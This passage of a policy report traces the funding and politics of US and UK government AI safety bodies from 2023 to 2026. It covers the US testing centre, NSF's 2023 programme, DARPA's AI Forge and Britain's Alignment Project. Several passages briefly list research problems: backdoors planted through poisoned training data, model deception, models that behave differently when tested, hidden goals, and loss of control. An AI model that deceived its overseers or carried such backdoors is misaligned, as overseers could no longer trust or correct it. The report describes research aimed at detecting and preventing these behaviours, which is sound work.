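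The centre survived, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name and told it to concentrate on national security and foreign AI. Some of the centre's supporters had also wanted a new name. Members of both parties had backed one in the previous Congress, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later tried to increase the centre's budget tenfold, was already planning a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

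In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended, but did not legally require, a long list of tasks for the centre, including developing tests and standards, bringing AI experts into government, and following AI progress in the United States and abroad. In September the centre published an evaluation that reported security risks and other shortcomings in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026.

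The centre's work changed less than its name. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing and studying leading models in the summer of 2026, as it had under Biden. Testing whether a model can find flaws in a bank's software, for example, is much the same work whether it is called safety or security. Some critics regret that the new mission leaves less room for subjects such as privacy and discrimination, but it is close to the narrow technical task that Dean Ball hoped Republicans would set.

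### Ten million dollars, or fifty-five

Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The trade press also cites a figure of $55 million, but *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that only $10 million of that is for the centre and the other $45 million is for research programmes elsewhere in NIST.

The statement that accompanies the spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, provides "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement science and, within that, "up to" $10 million for the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend $8 million on the centre and still comply.

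The Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for new computer systems at civilian agencies, also lent the centre $10 million to cover 2025 and 2026. IFP and Transformer both count half of this towards 2026, which brings the centre's total for that year to about $15 million. The exact split is uncertain, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records one transfer for computer modernization from the agency that runs the fund, of $4.3 million in 2025, and none in 2026. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers have preferred full repayment since May 2025, so a loan of this kind is a poor way to pay for permanent staff.

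IFP estimated what it would cost the centre to carry out every task the Action Plan assigns it. IFP guessed how many people each task would need after talking with organisations that test AI models and looking at staffing in similar bodies. It assumed a cost of roughly $350,000 a person, which is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by about 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. The last item in the table is the total minus the other items.

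| Work | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Following AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing results, setting international standards, working with industry | 10.2 |
| Managers, support staff, computing, contracts and overheads | about 32 |
| Total | up to 84 |

At $350,000 a person, the money for tests and standards would pay for about 70 people. IFP also priced a minimal centre at $26 million. That centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have no staff to spare for joint projects with DARPA.

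These figures are rough. Using the same salary for all staff overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Agencies with weapons expertise might develop some of the tests themselves, which would save the centre money. The organisations that IFP consulted make their living testing AI models, so they are unlikely to think that testing needs a smaller budget. But even if the estimate is $40 million too high, the full cost would still be nearly three times what the centre has.

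Transformer puts the funding of Britain's equivalent institute at almost six times the centre's $15 million, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times the $10 million appropriation. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, close to IFP's estimate for a full American centre. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending, but that comparison is less helpful because a test costs about the same whatever the size of the national budget.

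Alignment research would get little of the $84 million. A $3.5 million item covers work with researchers on interpretability and controlling models, but it must also pay for recruitment and hackathons. Some of the money for developing tests would go to open problems such as backdoors.

### A Republican president asks for more

The change of president did not reduce this funding. NIST's total appropriation for AI, the nearest continuous measure, rose from $51 million in 2025 to $56 million in 2026. However, NIST committed only $38 million during 2025 and planned to use the remainder to bring its 2026 spending to about $70 million.

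For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre, $16 million more than its base of $11 million. The increase would pay for 34 new posts and was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST as a whole by more than half. NIST planned to spend $11 million of it on rapid testing and $5 million on research and published evaluations that would promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Ball associated this last kind of political addition with Democrats.

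In its report on the 2027 bill, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered less than the president did. It proposed up to $15 million and told NIST to use part of it for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. That could leave the centre with less for its own work than it had in 2026, counting the loan. Congress has not settled the funding, and the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

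### The director, the reports and the White House

The centre lost much of its independence in 2026, more than a year after Trump took office. In April Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, became its director. The White House removed him four days later, and Transformer reports that one reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the centre for a few months. By November the head of NIST was filling in as director, according to the Associated Press.

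Burns's removal is strong evidence against Ball's view that Republicans could let good scientists do their work. It also makes recruitment harder, because most people who know how to test leading models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, and any of those companies could fall out with the president.

In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, even though it had asked Congress that spring for money to publish eight in 2027, rising to twelve a year by 2029.

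The halt came soon after an executive order of 2 June, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable. But that is a weak reason to withhold every report, including comparisons of American and Chinese models that the centre had published without apparent harm. University researchers lose the most, because few of them can test the strongest models themselves.

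The centre's latest name, CAISSI, dates from about the time Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts. NIST's old web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, and the centre was using its new name by 12 October.

On that day The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary of the report, they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials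 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were anonymous and the arrangement was informal, so it's hard to know who now gives the centre its orders.

### Little say over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The administration made its first major decisions about individual AI models in 2026. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and on the related model Fable. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government might be expected to want its own testers for such decisions.

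In Transformer's account, the centre's tests appear to have had little effect on what happened to Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to, formally made the decision, but the real argument was among people close to Trump, including Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall also held technical meetings with the company. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to help restore access.

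Some of the evidence for this is indirect. Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several weaknesses found by British testers and none found by the American centre. But public documents cannot show what the centre told officials in private. Transformer's main funder, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is also a large supporter of AI safety work, which gives Transformer a stake in the subject. Its account still fits the centre's vacant leadership and its silence since June.

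Trump is not solely to blame for the centre's lack of influence. No law has ever required the government or the companies to act on its findings, and under Biden the companies cooperated voluntarily. Biden never had to decide whether to block a model as capable as Mythos, so nobody knows how much weight he would have given the centre's advice.

The election also only partly explains what happened to the centre's independence. The centre kept publishing for more than a year under Trump, while few senior officials had much reason to care about its work. Interference began the same spring that Mythos made model testing a cabinet-level issue. Powerful newcomers then took over the subject from specialists, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. A different president might not have quarrelled with Anthropic and might have left Burns in his job, but any president would probably have wanted closer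 control of tests that could take an American company's best product off the market.

The centre's position inside NIST gave it only partial protection. The work survived, as technology assessment did at GAO. The office, its tests and at least some of its experts were still there in the summer of 2026, although the Associated Press mentions departures. NIST could not protect the director or the right to publish, because it also answers to the president. Judged by its budget alone, the centre came through the change of power rather well.

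### The case for being closer to the president

Some people told the Associated Press that the move towards the White House might give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the plan was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

This argument has some merit. A tester who can explain a result to the president's staff the same afternoon may do more good than one who publishes a careful report three months later. The people who decided what happened to Mythos had access to Trump, and the centre's scientists mostly did not. James Killian's ideas for research funding also made little progress until Eisenhower appointed him science adviser.

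Testers who work for the president's staff may learn which results are unwelcome. Trump wants American companies to stay ahead, and a finding that their best model is unsafe to release would hinder that. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and presidential discretion. If the centre worked in secret, outsiders would have no way to tell whether it had softened a finding.

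A centre could have both access and independence if it advised the White House privately but published most of its results and had a director whom the president could not easily dismiss. The current arrangement lacks both safeguards. It was only weeks old in November, so the promised influence and money may still arrive. The administration requested $27 million before the move, so that request was not a result of it.

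### Budd's letter and Obernolte's bill

The main attempts to protect the centre have come from Republicans. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, who were already helping to manage it. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings help other researchers. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give it more money and support. In November the centre was still not publishing.

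A letter cannot oblige the White House to do anything. The Commerce Department created the centre without an authorization from Congress, so a secretary could probably abolish it without a vote there. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a basis in law. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) shows four Republicans and one Democrat behind the bill when he introduced it on 18 June. The Democrat was Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and the Republicans included Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House science committee. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) later counted five Republicans and two Democrats, apparently including Obernolte.

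The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The text it considered, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep it inside NIST. Companies would submit models for testing voluntarily. The centre could not regulate them, and no government could use the information they provided to do so. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could advise the National Security Council directly. The centre could pay up to 15 experts more than normal federal rates, but no more than the vice president's salary.

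The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than IFP's minimal centre would cost. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said nobody could yet know the right figure. Babin also wanted more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer explains that a House rule stops a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that the centre's ceiling was $20 million.

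Obernolte had already sought the larger sum in his draft Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. The draft also included a pre-emption clause that would override many state AI laws, which most Democrats found too broad. The centre's funding stalled when it was combined with that clause, although a committee had unanimously approved funding in a separate Obernolte bill without it.

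The smaller bill would make the centre harder to close, but it would have changed little about the events of 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the White House could still have removed Burns. The director would decide whether to publish an evaluation. That is some improvement on the White House deciding, but a director who can be dismissed within four days may not insist on publication. The centre would close after five years unless Congress renewed it, even though the bill authorizes money for six.

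AIP listed no further action on the bill by mid-November. If the House and Senate do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it expires, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. They may also have to argue that the centre is still the right place for the work. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to submit powerful models for review before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would carry out the reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

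## Federal research grants for alignment, from the NSF programme of 2023 to AI Forge

The testing centre mostly pays its own staff, so it does little for the professors and doctoral students who depend on grants. The Biden administration began one relevant grant programme in 2023, and the Trump administration announced another in 2026. If AE Studio and Ball were right about Republicans, the 2026 programme should offer more money than the 2023 one, draw it mainly from defence agencies and fund narrower, more technical work.

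### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals on making AI systems safe. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system is one with a part that learns from data, so the programme covered self-driving cars and medical software as well as chatbots. NSF expected about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

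Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that money was part of the programme's $20 million, private donors covered a quarter of the cost and the government paid about $7.5 million a year. NSF could easily have found $5 million in its own budget, so the gift probably mattered more as a reason to start the programme than as income.

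The call was much more disciplined than Ball's picture of Democratic programmes suggests. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, then use mathematics or experiments to show how far the system met that standard. NSF would not consider work that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, a sensible protection against safetywashing. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers. The faults it wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment.

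The first awards were less focused on alignment than the call for proposals. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, and its summaries suggest that only two dealt directly with generative AI. A Harvard project looked for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check whether AI programs that generate sequences, such as text, obey safety constraints. Most of the other projects concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or the general theory of machines that learn by trial and error. A team at the University of Virginia, for instance, planned to create rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail. If the two generative AI projects received average-sized grants, they got about $2 million in total.

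That count is a little unfair to the programme. Methods for detecting when a system has met something unlike its training data could also help with language models, and few people in early 2023 expected chatbots to become agents so quickly. But the programme was still a small start, because it spent perhaps a fifth of its money on the kind of system that most worries alignment researchers.

NSF made its first awards fairly quickly. Proposals were due in May 2023, and by December *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) had reported the University of Pennsylvania's first-round grants. The second and last deadline was in January 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled machines, lists a second-round project that runs from October 2024 to September 2027.

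NSF has since archived the programme. The call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and its last deadline passed a year before Trump took office, so he did not have to cancel it. NSF planned to make the awards as "standard grants", for which it commits the whole sum at the start, and this gave them some protection from later budget cuts. The research could therefore continue after a change of party, even though the programme had no permanent place in the budget.

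### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

The Trump administration's reason for funding similar research was military. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer. This makes the model hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with NSF and the testing centre as partners. It also recommended prioritising the three subjects in the next national research plan and holding a hackathon for academics to look for faults in AI systems. It did not propose a sum for any of this.

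Recommendations of this kind often lead only to more documents. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. It found no public evidence either way for another 33. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and less on those for which they needed money from Congress.

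The DARPA programme did get started. At a DARPA workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA and NSF announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out the list as 15 challenges in three areas.

In one of the interpretability challenges, an AI agent fails only after a long series of steps, perhaps because of something it misread hours earlier. Researchers have to find the cause from the agent's behaviour alone. Such a method would be useful to anyone investigating an accident with a company's product without access to the company's model.

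DARPA defines control as making systems do what people intend and keeping people able to correct them. One challenge is to build models that recognise when a situation is beyond their abilities and stop to ask a person before doing anything serious. DARPA explains the problem much as an alignment textbook would, covering both badly specified goals and goals that a model learned wrongly in training.

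The third area, robustness, is about systems that keep working when someone attacks them. One challenge is that nobody can check every document in a training set taken from the internet, so an attacker who plants a few files there may be able to give the model a hidden backdoor. DARPA wants training methods that limit the damage, and tests that can detect a backdoor even if nobody finds the files.

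### Is there any money yet?

In their June announcement, DARPA and NSF asked universities to describe their expertise, computers and defence contacts by 22 June. They planned to use the replies to build a list of interested institutions, and did not offer grants. DARPA received nearly 130 replies.

A competition followed, and *About AI Forge*, on the website that the contractor GovSignals runs for the programme, explains the procedure. Each university may submit one proposal per round. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, passes the proposals to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. New rounds should come about every six months, and DARPA intends to revise its list of challenges equally often.

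*DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a guide for applicants, reported expected awards of about $750,000 to $3 million. The first round capped awards at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. That round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In August the programme's site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

The only public funding figure for the whole of AI Forge comes from a Pentagon press release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the joint interests of the Pentagon and NSF, but does not specify the period or which agency will pay. The $40 million would fund 26 one-year projects at $1.5 million each. AI Forge's annual budget would be twice that of the 2023 programme if the money is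 spent over two years, and the same if it is spent over four. The release also promises $200 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, so alignment is not the Pentagon's main scientific interest.

AI Forge's short projects are a weakness. Under the 2023 programme, $1.5 million could support a team for four years, at $375,000 a year. AI Forge may give a team the same amount to spend in one year. That suits a laboratory that already has the right people and wants to build a tool quickly, but a professor who wants to take on a doctoral student for five years would have to win several rounds in a row to keep the student.

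### How much of alignment a defence programme covers

A good part of DARPA's list is alignment research under another name. The overlap includes:

- tracing which processes inside a model cause a decision, and predicting how they will behave under stress
- models that pursue a goal their developers did not intend
- tests for deception, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested
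- hidden backdoors
- ways to check scientific work by AI systems that know more than the people checking it.

The research AI Forge supports is closer to the field's central concerns than most of the projects NSF funded in 2023. AI Forge also offers university researchers access to leading models and large amounts of computing power. Computing costs do not count towards the $1.5 million.

Secrecy has not been a problem so far. AI Forge accepts only fundamental research, the government's term for work that scientists can ordinarily publish, and expects grantees to release what they make under permissive open-source licences. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

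DARPA, a military customer, predictably leaves out harmful orders, conflicts between the company that runs a model and the person using it, and chatbots that flatter lonely users. Theory that might take a decade to produce results is unlikely to win a one-year contract that ends with a demonstration.

DARPA has also settled some questions in advance. One challenge concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps changing in response to new data after its release. These changes could invalidate the developers' earlier safety testing. In its guide, DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make the method secure. A team that suspected the risks were greater would have trouble writing a proposal.

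The 2023 programme accepted proposals from nonprofit research organisations, where much alignment work takes place, but only universities and military academies may lead an AI Forge project. Nonprofits can join as subcontractors if Riverside Research approves. Lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign team members need approval before Pitch Day. These conditions are ordinary for defence funding, but they exclude many people in a field that recruits internationally.

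The companies' role may cause more trouble than the army's. They helped to choose the research problems, and AI Forge relies on their models. DARPA tells them on its website that the programme will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies know more than anyone about how their models fail, so leaving them out would be silly. But a company might not want to lend its best model to a team that hopes to show the model is deceptive, and the public documents don't explain who would settle such a dispute.

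So far the prediction about Republicans has come partly true. A defence agency leads the new programme, and its research problems are narrower and more technical than those of 2023. The programme may also be larger, though in August it had not started any projects. Advances in AI, as well as party control, could explain the narrower focus. AI agents had become far more capable by 2026, and a Democratic administration might have turned to the same problems. The 2023 programme shows that Democrats could run a technical competition without adding many other goals.

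### The foundation's budget

NSF is a partner in AI Forge and the most likely home for any longer-term programme. The administration has twice tried to cut NSF's budget by more than half. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion, as Higher Ed Dive reported, but a Republican Congress provided $8.75 billion in a spending bill that passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the White House issued a statement supporting the bill the day before the House voted.

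The administration again sought to cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2027. It requested $3.96 billion, and the House Appropriations Committee offered $7 billion, a cut of 20 per cent, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28, as AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports. Senate Republicans published a draft on 12 November that would give NSF about $8.83 billion, an increase that McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, called modest. Until Congress agrees on a figure, NSF is operating at its 2026 funding level under a stopgap that passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

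The table shows what it would take to fit a new alignment programme of $100 million a year into each of these budgets. The last column shows the change from 2026 in funding for everything else NSF does.

| Proposal for fiscal 2027 | NSF budget ($ million) | Alignment programme's share | Change for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | 8,830 | 1.1% | −0.2% |
| House bill | 7,000 | 1.4% | −21.1% |
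| White House request | 3,963 | 2.5% | −55.9% |

Even the most generous proposal gives NSF only about $80 million more than in 2026, so a $100 million programme would exceed the whole increase by about $20 million. Under the House bill, it would deepen the cut to the rest of NSF by about one percentage point. The sum is small for the agency as a whole, but every other department would be losing people at the time, and their staff would notice a new programme.

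A cut also reduces funding for new programmes more than these averages suggest, because agencies must still meet earlier commitments, which also limited new grants at NIH. Suppose one of NSF's divisions has $1,000 million a year and owes $500 million of it to existing grants and facilities. A 20 per cent cut would leave it with $800 million, so the money for new grants would fall from $500 million to $300 million, or by 40 per cent. A new $10 million programme would then need 3.3 per cent of the money for new grants, up from 2 per cent. A 55 per cent cut would leave the division with $450 million, which is less than it already owes.

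Alignment might do better than the average subject in a smaller NSF. The administration's request would concentrate the remaining funds on AI and a few other technologies. The House committee told NSF to prioritize AI research that serves national security and encouraged studies of AI's effects on society. But officials could follow all these instructions without funding any alignment research, since most AI research aims to make systems more capable or put them to use.

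DARPA's share of AI Forge should be safer than NSF's. The defence budget was in line for large increases in November, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. If most of the $40 million comes from NSF, AI Forge will depend much more on how the House and Senate settle their disagreement.

### Political appointees and the choice of grants

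Congress can protect NSF's budget without protecting how NSF chooses its grants. The programme officers who now choose them are mostly career staff or academics on loan. An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to have senior political appointees review grants and to treat outside scientists' reviews only as advice. The White House budget office has since proposed a rule for federal grants that would let appointees choose which projects to fund.

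There is a respectable argument for giving political appointees a say over grants, since voters can remove a president but not a review panel, and panels tend to favour safe projects by established people. DARPA has always relied more on the judgment of individual managers than on panels, and AI Forge's council will choose its own winners. But DARPA hires its managers for their technical knowledge, and an appointee without it would have little to go on except the project's title, the university's name and the president's current opinion of the company whose model the researchers want to study. After the White House removed the testing centre's director within four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, a professor could reasonably wonder whether to name Anthropic in a proposal.

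The rule would also make alignment grants more sensitive to elections. At present, a new president mainly affects how much money NSF requests and which subjects it emphasises. If appointees made the final decision on grants, an administration that cared about alignment could, without a vote in Congress, fund a great deal of it within a year, and the next could stop just as quickly in the same way.

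The Senate's draft bills would not block the rule. The Stand Up for Science Foundation points out that the bills would hold the government to the overhead rates it agreed with universities in 2024, making it harder to impose lower ones. They would also require NSF to publish its funding calls on time, the foundation notes. The Senate committee also expressed alarm that the administration had dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees NSF and had approved the criteria reviewers used to judge the 2023 safety proposals.

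## Britain's AI institute after the 2024 change of government

Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023 under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister. Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute, renamed it and gave it a four-year budget. In 2025 the institute started a grant fund for alignment research. Britain is only one case, and its government controls public spending far more tightly than an American president does. But the case shows that a government AI safety body can survive a change of government and start funding alignment research when the new party in power wants to keep it.

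### From Sunak's taskforce to Labour's budget

The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government announced in April 2023. Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute was set up to test advanced models, support safety research and share its findings. It could not regulate companies or stop them from releasing a model.

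The institute's planned tests covered weapons and hacking, weak safeguards, and harm to society from bias or manipulation. They also covered loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene. It was therefore working on questions close to alignment from the start.

The exact amount the Conservatives gave the institute is unclear. The taskforce started with £100 million, but the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce was responsible for speeding up Britain's capability in large AI models. By November DSIT was counting the whole sum as funding for AI safety. It promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money, but did not publish the amount. If the £100 million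 was meant to last two financial years, the promise was worth about £50 million a year.

Labour's funding figures are clearer than the Conservatives'. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, gave the institute £240 million in *Spending Review 2025* (2025). That October, the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed the sum among its research budgets for the four financial years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. Labour roughly kept the Conservatives' promise and may have slightly improved on it.

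HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced much more money for the institute, another £120 million, on 24 October 2026, but gave no time period for it. If the money were spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

At mid-2026 exchange rates, £60 million was about $80 million, broadly in line with the press estimates of six to eight times the American testing centre's funding.

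The institute says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts the institute's workforce at over three times the American centre's. The founding document gave no staff numbers, only a plan for the taskforce's researchers to form the institute's core, so staff growth is harder to measure than funding growth.

### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He also created a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle's stated reasons were domestic, but Britain may also have been adapting to Washington, as JD Vance had mocked AI safety at the Paris summit days earlier.

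Critics thought the institute was giving up part of its job. Meyer (2025) was headlined *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The headline's second half refers to an agreement that the government had just signed with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now thought the government was turning towards military and security uses of advanced AI, although such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

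Kyle (2025) replied to some of these concerns in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He confirmed that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and said other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that the country must not ignore risks that come from the models themselves, rather than from people misusing them.

The critics were right about bias and discrimination, which the institute's founders had listed among its first priorities. Kyle had said his department would look after these subjects, but the next prime minister abolished the department 17 months later. Alignment, however, remained a priority under the new name, and the institute launched its largest alignment programme less than six months after the change.

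### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million on 30 July, with Canada's AI safety institute as a partner. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists partners including the Australian government's AI safety institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The announcements do not break down the rest, so the British taxpayer's share is unclear.

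The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries, fewer than 8 per cent of those that applied, received money. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

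One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act as possible, in order to reduce the risk of hidden goals. (Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, the kind of overlap that is hard to avoid in a small field.)

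In another project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI. They are studying, among other things, what changes when developers can decide what an AI system remembers. A developer can make an AI agent forget a negotiation, which an employer cannot do to a person, and this may offer new ways to control the agent's behaviour.

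At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can do well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will find. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it on larger models and see whether it can steer training away from simple solutions that are misaligned.

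This last project would probably struggle to win one of AI Forge's 12-month contracts. The British fund is also more clearly about alignment than NSF's 2023 programme. The table compares the three.

| | NSF programme (2023) | Alignment Project (2025) | AI Forge (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $20 million | £27 million (about $36 million) | $40 million |
| Largest grant | $1.5 million over four years | £1 million (about $1.3 million) | $1.5 million for one year |
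| Projects | 11 in the first round | 60 | none by August 2026 |
| Who can lead a project | American universities and nonprofits | universities and nonprofits in many countries | American universities and military academies |

The fund's future is less secure than the institute's. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for that summer. The AI Security Institute's website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, now says that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. The institute's budget is growing, but the £120 million announced in October is for testing, research and technical standards, and the Treasury did not mention alignment grants.

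OpenAI's gift raises a different problem, because the institute tests OpenAI's models. The institute does not depend on the gift to pay its own staff, since the money goes to outside researchers and OpenAI says that a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer it. But OpenAI provides a fifth of the fund's money, so the people who run the fund might hesitate to pay for research that could embarrass the company.

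### Why Labour kept the institute

British politicians had little reason to fight over the institute. It cost a tiny part of a research budget of more than £14 billion a year and did not force companies to do anything. Ian Hogarth, its chair under Sunak, still held the post in July 2026. Industry liked the institute too, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, welcomed the extra £120 million and noted that techUK had asked the government to increase the institute's funding.

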